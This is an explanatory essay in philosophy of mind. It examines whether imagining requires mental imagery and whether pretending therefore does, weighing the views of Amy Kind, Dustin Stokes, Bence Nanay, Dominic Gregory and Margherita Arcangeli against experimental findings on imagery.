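# Sensory and cognitive imagining, and whether pretending requires mental imagery

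## What is the difference between picturing something and imagining that it is so?

Imagination is the capacity to represent things without taking them to be actual or present. People use it when they plan a holiday, read a novel, guess what a rival will do next or play make-believe. Philosophers usually distinguish two kinds. One resembles perceiving, as when a person pictures a cat on the mat or runs a tune through her head. The other resembles believing, as when a person imagines that the war ended a year earlier, which she may do without any mental image. How the two are related bears on whether someone who had no mental images could still pretend.

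In *Mental imagery and fiction*, the philosopher Dustin Stokes describes two ways to imagine Socrates drinking hemlock, the poison used to execute him. You might picture him, perhaps with a goblet in his hand and his followers around him. Or you might imagine that he drank it without picturing anything. The imagined event is the same, but what Stokes calls the vehicle is picture-like in the first case and sentence-like in the second. He is cautious about the imageless case, writing that it seems possible, "or so some have claimed". Much of the dispute is about whether that case is really imagining or something less than imagining.

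Mental imagery can occur in any of the senses, not only sight. Amy Kind, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination*, borrows examples from Zeno Vendler that include the roar of a lion, the smell of frying onions and a pain in one's molar. Bence Nanay, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, follows psychologists in defining mental imagery as perceptual representation that no sensory input directly triggers. Stokes's working definition is narrower, because he is interested in what readers of fiction experience. For him a visual image resembles seeing, both in what it represents and in how it feels, but typically occurs without the outside cause that seeing would need. It also lacks "assertoric force", meaning that it does not present its object as being there now. Someone who hallucinates a redwood may well judge that there is one in front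 of her, but someone who visualises a redwood will not. Stokes leaves open whether there is also unconscious imagery; Nanay argues that there is.

Sensory imagining resembles perceiving and uses mental imagery. Cognitive imagining is imagining that something is the case. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Imagination in the Western Tradition*, Kind explains it by comparing it with belief. Sophie, an eight-year-old at the top of the Eiffel Tower, wrongly believes that she is on the tallest building in the world, and she imagines that a friendly dragon offers to fly her down. If she hears of a taller building, she ought to give up the belief, but nothing she learns about dragons obliges her to give up the imagining, because imagining does not by its nature aim at truth. Belief and imagining also lead to different actions, since people who believe that it is raining take an umbrella and people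 who imagine it usually don't. People draw inferences in much the same way from both, though. Someone who imagines playing tennis against Serena Williams will go on to imagine the ball coming at her very hard, just as someone who believed she was playing Williams would expect a hard ball.

To suppose that a certain candidate wins the next election is only to take that as a starting point and reason out what would follow, say for the economy. Philosophers have long disputed whether this is a kind of imagining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), as revised in 2026, lists Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft among those who think it is. Magdalena Balcerak Jackson disagrees, partly because she thinks imagining has a sensory side that supposing lacks. The answer affects the Socrates example. If supposing is imagining, then imageless imagining is easy to find, since anyone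 can suppose that Socrates drank the hemlock. If it isn't, someone who thinks imagining requires imagery can reply that the person who pictured nothing merely supposed it. But this reply needs independent support, because using imagery to distinguish imagining from supposing already assumes that all imagining involves imagery.

Unlike all of these, pretending is something people do out in the world. To pretend, in the sense used here, is to act as if something were so, in play or performance, without believing that it is. For example, a child might set out plastic cups for a tea party with no tea. This sense excludes pretending in order to deceive. The distinction between the act and the state of mind is fairly recent. Gilbert Ryle, whose attack on inner pictures is discussed below, used "imagination" and "pretence" interchangeably, and anyone who does that cannot properly ask whether one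 requires the other.

### Format, attitude and content

Nathanael Stein's *Taking the Heterogeneity (and Unity) of Imagination Seriously* (2024) treats the division between sensory and propositional imagining as the basic one in the field. These labels are convenient, but they conflate three contrasts.

Picturing something and imagining that it is so can differ in format, attitude or content. Format is the way in which a representation represents. Nanay's example is a red apple on a green table, which a picture and a sentence can both represent. Many parts of the picture stand for parts of the scene, but hardly any parts of the sentence do. Attitude is the way a mind relates to a content, for example by believing, desiring or imagining it. Philosophers call an imaginative attitude perception-like or belief-like depending on which ordinary state it resembles. On Currie and Ravenscroft's theory,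 to visualise the Statue of Liberty is to simulate seeing it, while to imagine that one is in New York is to simulate believing that one is. Content is what the imagining is about, which may be an object (an acorn) or a proposition (that Romeo is nearby).

A person can picture something without imagining that it is so, which means that the image alone does not reveal her attitude toward it. Suppose a woman reads a news alert that King's College is on fire. She may believe it and picture the flames at the same moment, without treating the fire as fictional. Likewise, in the Socrates example, most people who picture him with the goblet also believe that he drank from it.

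A mental image can accompany both imagining an object and imagining that something is so. When Juliet sits on a bench and forms an image of Romeo beside her, we can say equally well that she imagines Romeo or that she imagines that he is by her side. People can apparently also imagine an object without an image. Alan White, whom Kind cites, pointed out that people imagine a difficulty or an objection as easily as an elephant or a bus, though only the elephant and the bus readily bring a picture to mind. People can also use the same image to imagine different things. With a mental picture of a suitcase in the living room, someone can imagine the suitcase on its own or with a cat completely hidden behind it.

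"Sensory" describes a format, "propositional" a kind of content, and "belief-like" an attitude. The fact that cognitive imagining has a proposition as its content therefore does not show that it can occur without images, and anyone who thinks it can needs a separate argument.

### From images to propositions

For most of their history, Western philosophers explained imagination in terms of images. Aristotle held that people cannot think without them. Descartes observed that he could understand a thousand-sided figure as well as a pentagon, but could imagine only the pentagon, by turning his mind's eye on its five sides. There were exceptions. George Berkeley's puzzle about visualising something unseen, mentioned in the 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination*, arguably points to a way of entertaining things without an image. The first experimental psychologists,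 in the late nineteenth century, still put images at the centre of their science. Interest declined from about the 1920s. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes this to growing evidence for thought without images, which Francis Galton had already found among leading scientists, and to behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only what an observer can measure from outside. In 1949 Ryle argued that seeing something in the mind's eye no more involves an inner picture than a murder on stage involves a victim, an analogy set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ryle on Imagination*. By then, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2017), philosophers had largely stopped paying attention to imagination as a whole.

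When philosophers took up imagination again, they mostly wrote about imagining that something is so. Stokes singles out two books from 1990, by Currie and by Kendall Walton, which treat a reader of fiction as someone who make-believes that certain things are the case. Research on how people understand other minds, and on how they know what is possible, shifted towards this kind of imagining too. Walton did not reject images; he held only that imagining can occur without them. Psychologists, by contrast, had been returning to imagery since the 1960s, and Kind's defence of images in 2001 went against the trend in philosophy. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she traces the imageless theories partly to apparent counterexamples and partly to a worry that images are not the right "stuff" for a science of the mind. That worry looks much weaker now that neuroscientists routinely study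 imagery, but the counterexamples are harder to dismiss.

### The two-premise argument

Add a natural thought about pretending to the older view of imagination, and an argument follows:

(A) Pretending requires imagining.

(B) Imagining requires mental imagery.

So pretending requires mental imagery.

Resisting the conclusion requires rejecting or reinterpreting a premise, and the main positions in the literature differ over which one. Philosophers who accept imageless cognitive imagining reject premise B, which Kind defends. Peter Langland-Hassan, who explains pretending by ordinary beliefs, desires and intentions, accepts premise A only on a reading that involves no special imaginative attitude. People with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, seem to be a test case for the conclusion.

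The argument also needs "imagining" to mean the same thing in both premises, and this is its weakest point. Premise A is most plausible if it is about cognitive imagining, since a child who pretends that an empty cup is full must in some way entertain the thought that it is full. Premise B is most plausible if it is about sensory imagining, which uses imagery by definition. If the two premises are about different kinds of imagining, the conclusion does not follow.

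One of Ryle's examples shows how hard it is to keep both premises. Children playing at bears get down on their hands and knees, growl at one another and perhaps build dens from sofa cushions. As Kind describes the case, they need not picture furry paws or a snowbound den while they do it. She suggests that a defender of images could reply that the children are being imaginative without exercising their imaginations. This reply keeps B but gives up A, because the children are still pretending.

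### Four senses of "requires"

The psychologist Alan Leslie asked in 1987 how a child can think about a banana as if it were a telephone. Leslie (1994) returned to the example with a mother who talks to a banana, which two-year-olds can make sense of. A girl of about that age might hold a banana to her ear and say hello to her father. The claim that her game requires imagery could mean at least four things.

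He might mean that imagery is part of what pretending is. In that case, a girl who lifts the banana and chatters into it with no mental image of a telephone, visual or otherwise, is not pretending, even if she seems to be. This claim covers every possible pretender, so one clear case of pretending without imagery would refute it.

Or he might mean that imagery causes the pretending. Perhaps an image of a telephone starts the game and guides it, so that the child puts the banana to her ear instead of her mouth and pauses where her father would be answering. Without the image, she wouldn't start the game. That would be a fact about how this child's mind works, or how human minds work, and a different kind of mind might produce the same game in another way.

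Imagery could also matter for learning to pretend. Substituting one object for another is among the earliest forms of pretence, according to *The Development of Substitute Object Pretense*, and the 2018 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts the first signs of pretend play at around 15 months and explicit play with props by 24 months. A child may have to picture a telephone the first few dozen times she pretends that something else is one, and later stop needing the picture, just as she will stop counting on her fingers. Someone who had never had imagery but could still pretend would be a counterexample to this idea, whereas an adult who kept pretending after losing her imagery would not, because she could have used imagery when she learned.

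The weakest possibility is that imagery enriches pretending but isn't required for it. Hearing her father's voice in her head makes the girl enjoy the game more and play longer, but she would have been pretending without it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hidé Ishiguro held a similar view of imagining in general. She thought that for many people images are "merely psychological accompaniments" of imaginative work, though a limited number of people might need them as tools for some kinds of imagining. If so, one child might use an image as a tool in her game, while the same image only accompanied her brother's.

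The senses matter because the two premises tend to use different ones. Kind means B in the strongest sense, as a condition that anything must meet to be an act of imagination. Judging by the survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many defenders of A are asking a causal question, namely what guides a child's behaviour while she plays. If both are right, children like the girl with the banana always have some imagery when they pretend. It would not follow that the imagery helps guide their behaviour, and nothing would follow about a pretender whose behaviour has other causes.

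## Is an image needed for every act of imagining?

By the end of the twentieth century, few philosophers would have defended premise B, that imagining requires mental imagery. In *Putting the Image Back in Imagination* (2001), Kind tried to revive it with a theory she calls the imagery model. She wanted to answer both worries that had turned philosophers against images, the scientific one and the apparent counterexamples.

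On this model, imagery is necessary for imagining but not sufficient. It is easy to accept that imagery is not sufficient. Suppose a woman sees her two dogs snuggled up on the couch and remembers the scene the next day. She has an image of the dogs, but she isn't imagining them. Kind uses this example in *Why We Need Imagination* against Langland-Hassan, whose category of imagistic imagining includes memories, hopes and intentions as long as they contain an image. The claim that imagery is necessary is controversial. Kind applies it to every act of imagining, so one clear case of imagining without an image would refute it.

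### What an image would explain

Kind argues that imagining has certain features and that a theory that includes images explains them best. She doesn't try to derive her thesis from the meaning of the word "imagine". Stokes lists three of these features. Imagining is directed at something, since nobody can imagine without imagining something, such as a dragon, a sunset or a lost election. It is something a person does rather than something that happens to her. And it has a qualitative character, which means there is something it is like to do it.

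Mental images might help explain why imagining is about something, since an image already represents something. The philosopher Dominic Gregory, in *Imagination and Mental Imagery* (2016), points out that this explanation works only if the image helps to determine what the person imagines. People also have to form their images, often with some difficulty. Descartes thought that imagining takes an "effort of mind" that pure understanding does not, and Kind cites him with approval. Images might also help explain the qualitative character of imagining, since visualising a redwood feels something like seeing one.

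The first two features give Kind less support than the last. A belief about redwoods is also directed at something, and it need not involve a picture of any. Walton thinks that people can imagine without images, but he agrees with Kind that imagining is an activity, since he takes it to involve doing something with a proposition beyond having it in mind. A theory without images can therefore account for direction and activity reasonably well, so Kind's argument depends heavily on whether the experience of imagining has to be sensory.

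### One image, several imaginings

Kind herself raises the hard case of imagining that Bill Clinton has a secret desire to be a rock and roll star. No mental image can show that Clinton has this desire, let alone that he is keeping it secret, yet anyone can imagine that he does. The same problem arises with imagining Clinton doing budget calculations in his head. Kind replies that many different images would do. One person might picture Clinton with his face scrunched up, another might picture him staring out of a window, and a third might picture him in the shower. She insists only that there be some image.

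For this to work, she has to allow that the image leaves a good deal open, and she does. She holds that every imagining contains an image, but denies that the image settles which imagining it is. Christopher Peacocke's earlier example of the suitcase with or without a cat hidden behind it shows why she is right. Peacocke attributes the difference between the two imaginings to what the person "S-imagines", where the S stands for "suppose". In one of them, the person takes it, within the imagining, that there is a cat behind the suitcase. He doesn't equate S-imagining with supposing in general, but a person's images don't determine the content of either.

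Stokes gives the example of a picture of a man on a steep hill. Someone could use it to imagine the man trudging up the hill or moonwalking down it. People can also use quite different images, some realistic and some cartoonish, to imagine that a cat is on a mat.

Although the image doesn't settle the matter by itself, Kind says it "captures" the object, and she compares it to paint. Someone painting a portrait of Clinton uses paint to depict him, but the portrait is not of the paint. Similarly, someone who imagines Clinton uses an image to direct her imagining at him, but she is not imagining the image.

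Gregory calls an imagining "imagistic" if an image helps to determine its content, and "purely imagistic" if the image determines all of it. Imagining a cat just by visualising one is purely imagistic. If the image shows a fat tabby in profile, the person has imagined exactly that. But she can use the same image to imagine a cat whose owners have recently flown to Paris. The image still determines how the cat looks, but she has to add the trip by something like supposition.

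Sometimes the person discards part of what the image shows. Few people, Gregory included, can visualise a regular heptagon accurately. He suggests visualising a hexagon and adding that the intended shape is of the same general kind but has seven sides. The same approach applies to Berkeley's puzzle about visualising something unseen, which came up earlier as a possible sign of thought without images. Perhaps a person can only visualise a tree as someone would see it. Bernard Williams replied that she can still imagine an unseen tree by visualising a tree and leaving the observer out. Since her imagining includes an image, the puzzle gives little support to the idea of imagining without one.

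These examples refute the view that images supply all the content of an imagining, which Descartes held on one reading, but they don't refute Kind's view. Gregory tentatively suggests that, for Kind, every imagining features an image, and the image determines at least part of what the person imagines.

Gregory finds it "wholly unsatisfying" for her to fall back on the weaker claim that some image must be present, whatever it shows, and it's hard to disagree. If a man could imagine Clinton's secret desire while the only image in his mind was of a red wheelbarrow, there would be no reason to think he needed that image to imagine the desire.

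### Imagining with nothing to picture

Kind's critics therefore need an example of imagining whose content doesn't depend on an image. Gregory offers a simple one, which is imagining that nothing has any secret desires. Here there is no particular object, such as Clinton, for an image to capture. An image also can't show that something is absent from the whole world, since a picture without squares doesn't show that there are no squares anywhere. One could visualise a person and suppose that he, like everything else, lacks secret desires. Gregory calls this procedure "baroque" and asks why anyone would insist on it unless they were already convinced that imagining needs images.

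Stokes thinks such cases turn up on almost every page of ordinary fiction. In a passage he quotes from Kurt Vonnegut's *Breakfast of Champions*, the narrator reports that there are a quadrillion nations in the Universe, and that only the nation of Dwayne Hoover and Kilgore Trout has an anthem of pure gibberish sprinkled with question marks. It is also the only nation on the planet with a law that nobody may dip the flag to any person or thing. A reader can picture Hoover and Trout, but that picture doesn't show that there are a quadrillion nations or that only one has such a law. Readers of a novel have to imagine one thing after another like this. Stokes finds it implausible that they form a suitable image every time, and one exception is enough to show that imagining doesn't always require an image.

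The passage is less decisive than he makes it sound. Kind could say that an image of the flag picks out the nation, much as an image of Clinton picks out Clinton, and that supposition supplies the rest. Even for the quadrillion nations, a reader might picture a night sky crowded with flags. The same image would serve for a million nations, but Kind has already granted that images leave such things open. Gregory's example is clearer, because it has no object that an image could pick out. Vonnegut's passage does illustrate that a reader can go straight through it without picturing any flags, and apparently still be imagining all the way.

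Stokes uses experiments that Bergen and colleagues published in 2007 to examine whether people form images when they take in sentences like these. Participants looked at a cross in the middle of a screen for a second, then heard a short sentence. A fifth of a second later, a circle or a square appeared above, below or to one side of the cross, and they pressed a key to identify it. They were slower to identify shapes in the upper part of the screen after "The mule climbed", and slower with shapes in the lower part after sentences about downward movement, such as "The chair toppled". The likely explanation is that they had formed an image of the scene without being asked to, and that the image interfered with seeing in the same region.

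Metaphors such as "Oil prices climbed above $51 per barrel" did not slow anyone down. Neither did abstract sentences like "The figures doubled", even though people associate the verb "double" with upward movement when it stands alone. Stokes concludes that readers either don't form images for such sentences or form them too slowly to keep up with the story. He concedes that images for figurative language may come at a different time, when these experiments would miss them.

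The method is also limited to detecting images that take up the upper or lower part of the visual field, so a participant who heard about oil prices and pictured a petrol pump straight ahead might show no delay. More importantly, the participants only had to listen, so Kind can say that they understood the sentence about oil prices without imagining anything. The experiments make it plausible that people can understand abstract prose without images, but that is compatible with her thesis. Stokes could have appealed to people with aphantasia, who would be the most direct counterexample if their reports are accurate, but he deliberately sets them aside.

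### Is the reader only supposing?

Kind can admit that Vonnegut's reader has no image but deny that she is imagining. The reader may merely suppose that there are a quadrillion nations, as a student might suppose that snakes are mammals for the sake of a proof. Or she may conceive of it, as philosophers do when they work out what a concept allows. Kind has distinguished imagining from supposing since her 2001 paper. But she has to draw the distinction without relying on images, or her thesis will be true by definition.

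In *Why We Need Imagination*, Kind distinguishes imagining from supposing and conceiving in several ways that don't mention images. She treats imagining as a skill, whereas supposing is never difficult, nobody is better at it than anyone else, and it makes no sense to practise it. People also resist imagining some things that they can easily suppose. Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan, whom Kind quotes, find it easy to suppose that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker is the smallest prime number but hard to imagine it. Kind becomes anxious when she imagines the world going through another pandemic, but feels nothing when she only supposes it. She distinguishes conceiving from imagining by its purpose. People conceive in order to understand their concepts and the limits of those concepts, and they imagine in order to get a sense of what a situation would be like.

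Kind says that someone can distinguish imagining from conceiving without holding that imagining involves anything like a sensory presentation, although on her preferred view it does. Her reclassification is therefore a substantive claim that could be false, and it seems to be false for some readers of fiction. Stokes observes that readers find Yossarian's opinions in *Catch-22* funny, feel for the lost narrator of *On the Road*, and wonder about Vonnegut's flag law. They aren't analyzing concepts, and they don't believe what they read. They are also doing more than supposing, since by Kind's own account supposing doesn't engage people's emotions. If any of them does this without an image, that reader is a counterexample to her claim.

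A better reply than redefinition can be drawn from Kind's *The Heterogeneity of the Imagination* (2013), which describes a logic teacher who asks her class to suppose that the room is full of snakes. Some students can't help imagining the snakes as well, and the imagining, not the supposition, makes them afraid. Similarly, Vonnegut's reader may suppose that there are a quadrillion nations, but laugh because she pictures a crowd struggling solemnly through a gibberish anthem. This hypothesis is reasonable but risky, because it implies that a reader who forms no images would feel nothing. It also fits some passages badly. Yossarian objects to the pennants that squadrons win as prizes because no money or privileges go with them. The humor is in his reasoning, and it is hard to think of an image that would make it funnier.

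Gregory considers whether his own example might also be mere supposing, but he rejects this too quickly. He notes that people can suppose that it is both raining and not raining but can't imagine it. He finds no such difficulty in imagining that nothing has secret desires, so he sees no reason to classify it as supposing. But people can also suppose things that are possible, so the absence of a contradiction doesn't show whether they are imagining or supposing. Kind's tests of feeling and skill would be better evidence, though it is not obvious what results they would give for a thought as bare as this one.

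Kind could still argue that only an image explains the qualitative character of imagining. Stokes answers that things other than images have a qualitative character too. A reader who is told that a man fell into a despair as deep as a black hole may feel for him or puzzle over what happened to him, and there is something it is like to do either. If Kind insisted that the feel of imagining must be sensory, she would be assuming what she set out to prove, and the charge that she wins by definition would be fair here.

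### How much of the thesis does Kind keep?

Philosophers use imagination to explain many activities, and Kind's 2013 paper asks whether it could be the same thing each time. She looks at four: understanding other people's minds, finding out what is possible, responding to fiction, and pretending. She concludes that no single mental activity could explain all four, because they make conflicting demands on it. Although the 2001 paper addresses a different question, this conclusion changes what its thesis can explain.

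Carole is trying to guess her opponent's next move in the board game Settlers of Catan. On one popular theory, simulation theory, she does this by taking on imaginative stand-ins for his beliefs and desires, and the stand-ins for beliefs include suppositions. Sam visualises the room rearranged to find out whether his piano would fit where the couch is. Imagining can only tell him what is possible if it has trouble with impossibilities, and supposing has no trouble with them. Dennis is overcome when Cedric dies in the Harry Potter novel he is reading, but philosophers who imagine zombies, creatures physically like humans but without consciousness, are not upset about the lives zombies lead. When Christopher pretends to be Obi-Wan Kenobi, philosophers expect his imagining to explain why he swings a tree branch at his brother, whereas Carole's stand-in states must not lead her to act as her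 opponent would.

Kind does not retract her 2001 thesis. She still believes that there is a distinctive activity of imagining. (Nanay, in *Against imagination*, is more radical and questions whether the everyday concept is useful at all.) When she reports that most philosophers think people can imagine without imagery, she cites her own 2001 paper as an exception. But if philosophers have been using one word for several activities, a proof that one of them requires images would not show that the others do. The imagery model naturally fits Sam's visualising but not Carole's guesswork.

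Kind's later division of imagining into three kinds seems at first to go further. In *Why We Need Imagination*, she illustrates it with her dogs. Imagining *that* they have wriggled out under the back gate and are partying with the neighbours' dogs in the park is propositional. Imagining their guilty-looking faces or happy barks is imagistic. Imagining being overcome with panic on finding the yard empty is experiential, and resembles having the experience. If propositional imagining is a separate kind, Kind seems to have conceded that some imagining does without images.

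She hasn't quite given up the 2001 thesis. She presents the division as a common one that people on all sides can use, and the remark about her own preferred view comes a few pages later. Someone could still hold that imagining that the dogs are in the park has a proposition as its content and uses an image to capture the dogs. But she now relies on this view very little. She argues that imagining is a skill, that it can meet with resistance and that it differs from supposing, and she applies all of this to propositional imagining without appealing to images for support. A reader could accept all of those arguments and still reject the 2001 thesis.

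She would like to extend the notion of imagery beyond the senses to include emotional imagery, which would make the thesis easier to defend in one respect. The reader who feels a trace of the despairing man's misery might then count as having an image of it, and Stokes's point about feelings would be much less persuasive. But premise B would then be a weaker claim, since someone could have emotional imagery without any perception-like imagery.

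### Kind on pretending

Kind appears to accept a version of premise A as well. She lists pretending among the activities for which people rely on imagination. In the 2013 paper she also assumes that philosophers who explain pretending by imagination mean actual exercises of it, not mere inventiveness. This is in tension with the defence against Ryle's example that she suggested elsewhere, that children playing at bears are being imaginative without exercising their imaginations. Gregory offers the defender of images a milder version of that reply, that roaring and gnashing one's teeth doesn't guarantee that one is imagining anything.

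Given her 2013 argument, Kind can hold both premises without accepting that pretending requires imagery. The imagining behind Christopher's sword fight may not be the same activity as Sam's visualising, in which case premises A and B are about different things. One of her later examples suggests this. She describes children so absorbed in being cats that they no longer ask themselves what a cat would do and simply do it, effortlessly. On the imagery model, imagining is something a person actively does with an image. The children are certainly still pretending while they meow and paw at the door, but it's far from clear that they are actively using an image the whole time.

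## Is having a mental image the same as imagining?

If imagining is something a person does with an image, as Kind holds, then it takes more than having the image. Bence Nanay and Margherita Arcangeli accept this, but they disagree about whether anyone can imagine without imagery, and Nanay also doubts that "imagination" is a useful idea for explaining the mind. Their disagreement affects the meaning of premise B, that imagining requires imagery. The premise is a bold claim if imagery is a picture that the person notices in her mind's eye, but it is much easier to accept if imagery includes activity in her visual system that she knows nothing about.

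### Perceptual representation without a direct trigger

In his book *Mental Imagery* (2023), Nanay defines mental imagery as perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger. Sensory input means an event in a sense organ, such as light striking the retina. A perceptual representation is one that the perceptual system uses, and Nanay takes processing in the early sensory areas of the cortex to be enough for that. The input triggers a representation directly if no other representation comes in between, whether a higher-level one, such as an intention, or one from another sense or another part of the same scene.

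When you close your eyes and visualise an apple, higher-level processes trigger the imagery. When you hear a friend on the phone and his face comes to mind, hearing triggers it, since the sound can affect your visual system only through an auditory representation. And if a blank sheet of paper covers the middle of a scene, your visual system may continue the lines at the paper's edges into the part you can't see. All three cases are imagery on Nanay's definition. He uses a metaphor from neuroscience that compares the early visual areas to a blackboard. In ordinary perception the pattern on the retina goes onto the board automatically, and anything else that draws on the board produces imagery.

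Nanay's definition is broad, but it excludes some experiences that seem very much like images. Someone who presses on her eyeballs and sees spots of light has no imagery by this definition, because the pressure stimulates her retinas. In a 1910 experiment, Perky asked people to visualise objects while they looked at a white wall, and secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. The participants thought they were visualising, but by Nanay's definition they were seeing, so people can be wrong about whether an experience is imagery.

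Much of the imagery that interests Nanay is part of ordinary seeing. When you see a cat behind a picket fence, your visual system represents the strips of cat that the slats cover, though no light from them reaches your eyes. It does the same in Nanay's supermarket example, where your phone blocks part of another shopper's coat. A sheet of purple paper might also prompt you to visualise a purple dinosaur, so that you see the purple while having imagery of the dinosaur.

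In these mixed cases, Nanay counts the result as imagery if nearby processing triggers a representation, and as perception if it only modifies a representation that the input has already triggered. A commentary on the Brains blog, *Language and Mental Imagery*, expresses reservations about this fine distinction. The cat example gives one possible reason for doubt, since it is hard to say whether the visible strips trigger a new representation of the hidden ones or only modify a single representation of a cat.

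### Images that nobody notices

The definition doesn't mention consciousness, and Nanay thinks it shouldn't. There is a lot of evidence that people can perceive things unconsciously. For example, a picture shown too briefly for them to notice can still affect what they do next. If imagery is the same sort of processing with a different trigger, it would be arbitrary to insist that imagery must be conscious. Psychologists also often infer imagery from behaviour alone, without needing to ask people what they experienced. In mental rotation experiments, for example, people take longer to judge whether two three-dimensional shapes are the same when the angle between them is greater.

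His most direct evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Kwok and colleagues. It uses binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different picture and the viewer sees the two alternately rather than as a blend. If you visualise a red apple beforehand, a red picture is more likely to dominate. Kwok and colleagues showed people a phrase such as "red apple" or "green apple" for three seconds, then told them either to imagine the object or to avoid imagining it for seven seconds. People pressed a button if they imagined it when they were trying not to. Even when they reported no such slip, the colour they had tried not to imagine dominated more often, by about as much as when they had imagined it on purpose. To check whether the words alone were responsible, the experimenters showed a very bright yellow stimulus during the seven seconds, which interferes with processing in the early visual areas.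 The effect disappeared, as one would expect if it depended on something sensory.

This is good evidence that people who reported no image had something image-like, but weaker evidence that they had no conscious image. They might not have pressed the button for a faint or very brief flash of red, especially if they were trying not to have it. The yellow light can't settle this, since it would disrupt a faint conscious image as easily as an unconscious one. Nanay admits that anyone who doubts that perception can be unconscious will doubt this argument too, though he has a separate argument based on aphantasia.

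If there is unconscious imagery, Peacocke's two suitcase imaginings may involve different images. Nanay cites neuroscientific evidence that early visual processing differs between imagining the suitcase alone and imagining it with a cat hidden behind it, and on his definition the imagery then differs as well. Kind's point that one image can serve for several imaginings would still hold for conscious imagery, but it might be false of imagery in Nanay's sense.

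### Imagery without imagining

Nanay's favourite examples of imagery without imagining are flashbacks and earworms, the unwanted tunes that keep repeating in people's heads. He argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that imagining is something people do, typically voluntarily, whereas an earworm happens to them.

People can imagine things without wanting to. Kind describes a child at bedtime who starts imagining a monster in the closet, although her parents have just checked it, and an adult who can't reach a partner by phone and starts imagining an affair. She classifies both states as imaginings, and surely she is right. So an earworm being unwelcome doesn't show that the person isn't imagining the tune.

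Flashbacks are a better example of mental imagery without imagining. Someone who relives a car crash is representing something she takes to have happened, so her state is closer to remembering than to imagining. Seeing a cat through a picket fence is even less like imagining, because nobody would say that a person imagines part of every cat she sees this way. But a reader who hadn't already accepted Nanay's definition of imagery might deny that this case involves any. A flashback counts as imagery on almost any definition, so it is enough to show that a person can have a mental image without imagining.

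### Imagining that Paris is the capital of Italy

Nanay does not accept the reverse, imagining without imagery. He allows only that someone may imagine without *conscious* imagery, for example when she imagines that Paris is the capital of Italy and no picture comes to mind. In his encyclopedia entry, he leaves it to experiments to decide whether imagining always involves imagery, but in the book and in *Against imagination* he thinks there is already enough evidence that it does.

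In one argument, he assumes that people rely on language to imagine that something is so, and claims that language processing always involves imagery. It takes less than a tenth of a second for a verbal label to affect how people recognise shapes, which he thinks is too fast for a signal to travel up to later stages of processing and back down. People also remember concrete words such as "homeowner" better than equally common abstract ones such as "homology", and one long-standing explanation is that concrete words come with more definite imagery. So someone who imagines that Paris is the capital of Italy might have faint imagery of the taste of good coffee in a Parisian café.

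The coffee example does not support premise B much more than the red wheelbarrow example did. Nanay concedes that the taste of coffee need not determine what the person imagines. He also concedes that imagery occurs when people merely suppose things, since they use language for that too. He cites the experiments by Bergen and colleagues in support, but the abstract sentences in those experiments did not slow anyone down. He could reply that the imagery for those sentences was too indefinite to interfere with seeing a circle or a square. That may be true, but the abstract sentences would still not support his view.

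Nanay's other argument is better. To suppose that *a* equals *b*, someone only has to grasp the proposition. Imagining that Paris is the capital of Italy takes longer, because she also has to fill it in, which Nanay calls elaboration. He argues that elaboration can't consist only of further propositions, because people add those to suppositions too. In a proof by contradiction, for example, a mathematician supposes something and derives consequences until she reaches a contradiction. He concludes that imagery must make the difference. On this account, imagining that something is so means supposing it and elaborating it with imagery, which may be unconscious. Nanay thinks this would explain why imagining stirs people's feelings and why some people are better at it than others. He also thinks that when people resist imagining something they can easily suppose, the elaboration fails.

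Images don't explain the resistance very well. In Kendall Walton's standard example, a sentence states that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. People can suppose this, but they resist imagining it. They could picture the killing, but the picture would look the same whether she had done right or wrong. Nanay could reply that the image itself is horrifying, and that this clashes with the approval. That is plausible for Giselda, but it doesn't explain the resistance to Doggett and Egan's example of Robert Stalnaker as the smallest prime number, because nothing in that example is horrifying.

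### Arcangeli on content and attitude

In *Book Symposium*, a 2024 exchange with Nanay on the blog The Junkyard, Margherita Arcangeli disagrees with him about how imagining differs from supposing. Nanay looks at the format in which people represent the content, but she thinks the difference lies in what they do with it. When people suppose that Paris is the capital of Italy, they treat it as true and have to stick to what follows logically, for instance that Rome no longer is. When they imagine it, they explore the possibility in different directions, perhaps picturing or simply thinking that the Colosseum now stands near the Eiffel Tower. On her view, they could do this entirely in propositions, without any mental image, and still be imagining.

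Like Currie and Ravenscroft, Arcangeli holds that to imagine is to recreate some other state of mind, such as perceiving or believing. She calls these perception-like and belief-like imagining, and treats both as attitudes. Imagery, on her view, is a kind of content that perception-like imagining uses and that other states, such as memories, can use too. Kind points out a difficulty for such theories. If people can recreate beliefs and perceptions, they can presumably recreate desires and emotions too, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any imaginative desires. This doesn't seem to worry Arcangeli, who mentions desire-like and hope-like imagining. Kind reports that she also counts supposing as a separate type of imagining.

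If Arcangeli is right, a person could imagine that Paris is the capital of Italy without any imagery, conscious or unconscious, and premise B would be false. Nanay's account rules this out. The two accounts also differ over people who use images when they suppose. A student might begin a geometry proof by supposing that two parallel lines meet, and picture them meeting to work out what follows. On Nanay's account, she is imagining in the same way as a daydreamer, because she has elaborated a proposition with imagery. On Arcangeli's account, she is still supposing, because she has to accept the consequences, whatever they are. Arcangeli's description is more natural. Nanay could answer that the picture merely accompanies the proof, but if the student finds the contradiction by inspecting the picture, the picture plainly contributes to the proof.

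Dan Cavedon-Taylor, in a 2021 paper also called *Mental Imagery*, raises a problem that suggests a similar conclusion. He argues that philosophers who treat imagery as perceptual misdescribe the aim and accuracy conditions of "projected" imagery, which people place in the scene in front of them. Suppose a woman pictures a sofa in her empty living room. If her image is a perceptual representation of the room, she seems to be representing the room wrongly. But she has made no mistake, because she is only wondering what to buy. She would be mistaken if she had the same image and believed the sofa was there, so whether she is mistaken depends on her attitude, not on the image alone.

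Arcangeli still needs to say more about what the attitude is. People have to respect consequences when they imagine as well as when they suppose, which is why someone who imagines playing Serena Williams expects a hard ball. And if imagining is the freer of the two attitudes, one would expect the claim about Giselda to be easier to imagine than to suppose, yet people resist imagining such claims and never resist supposing them.

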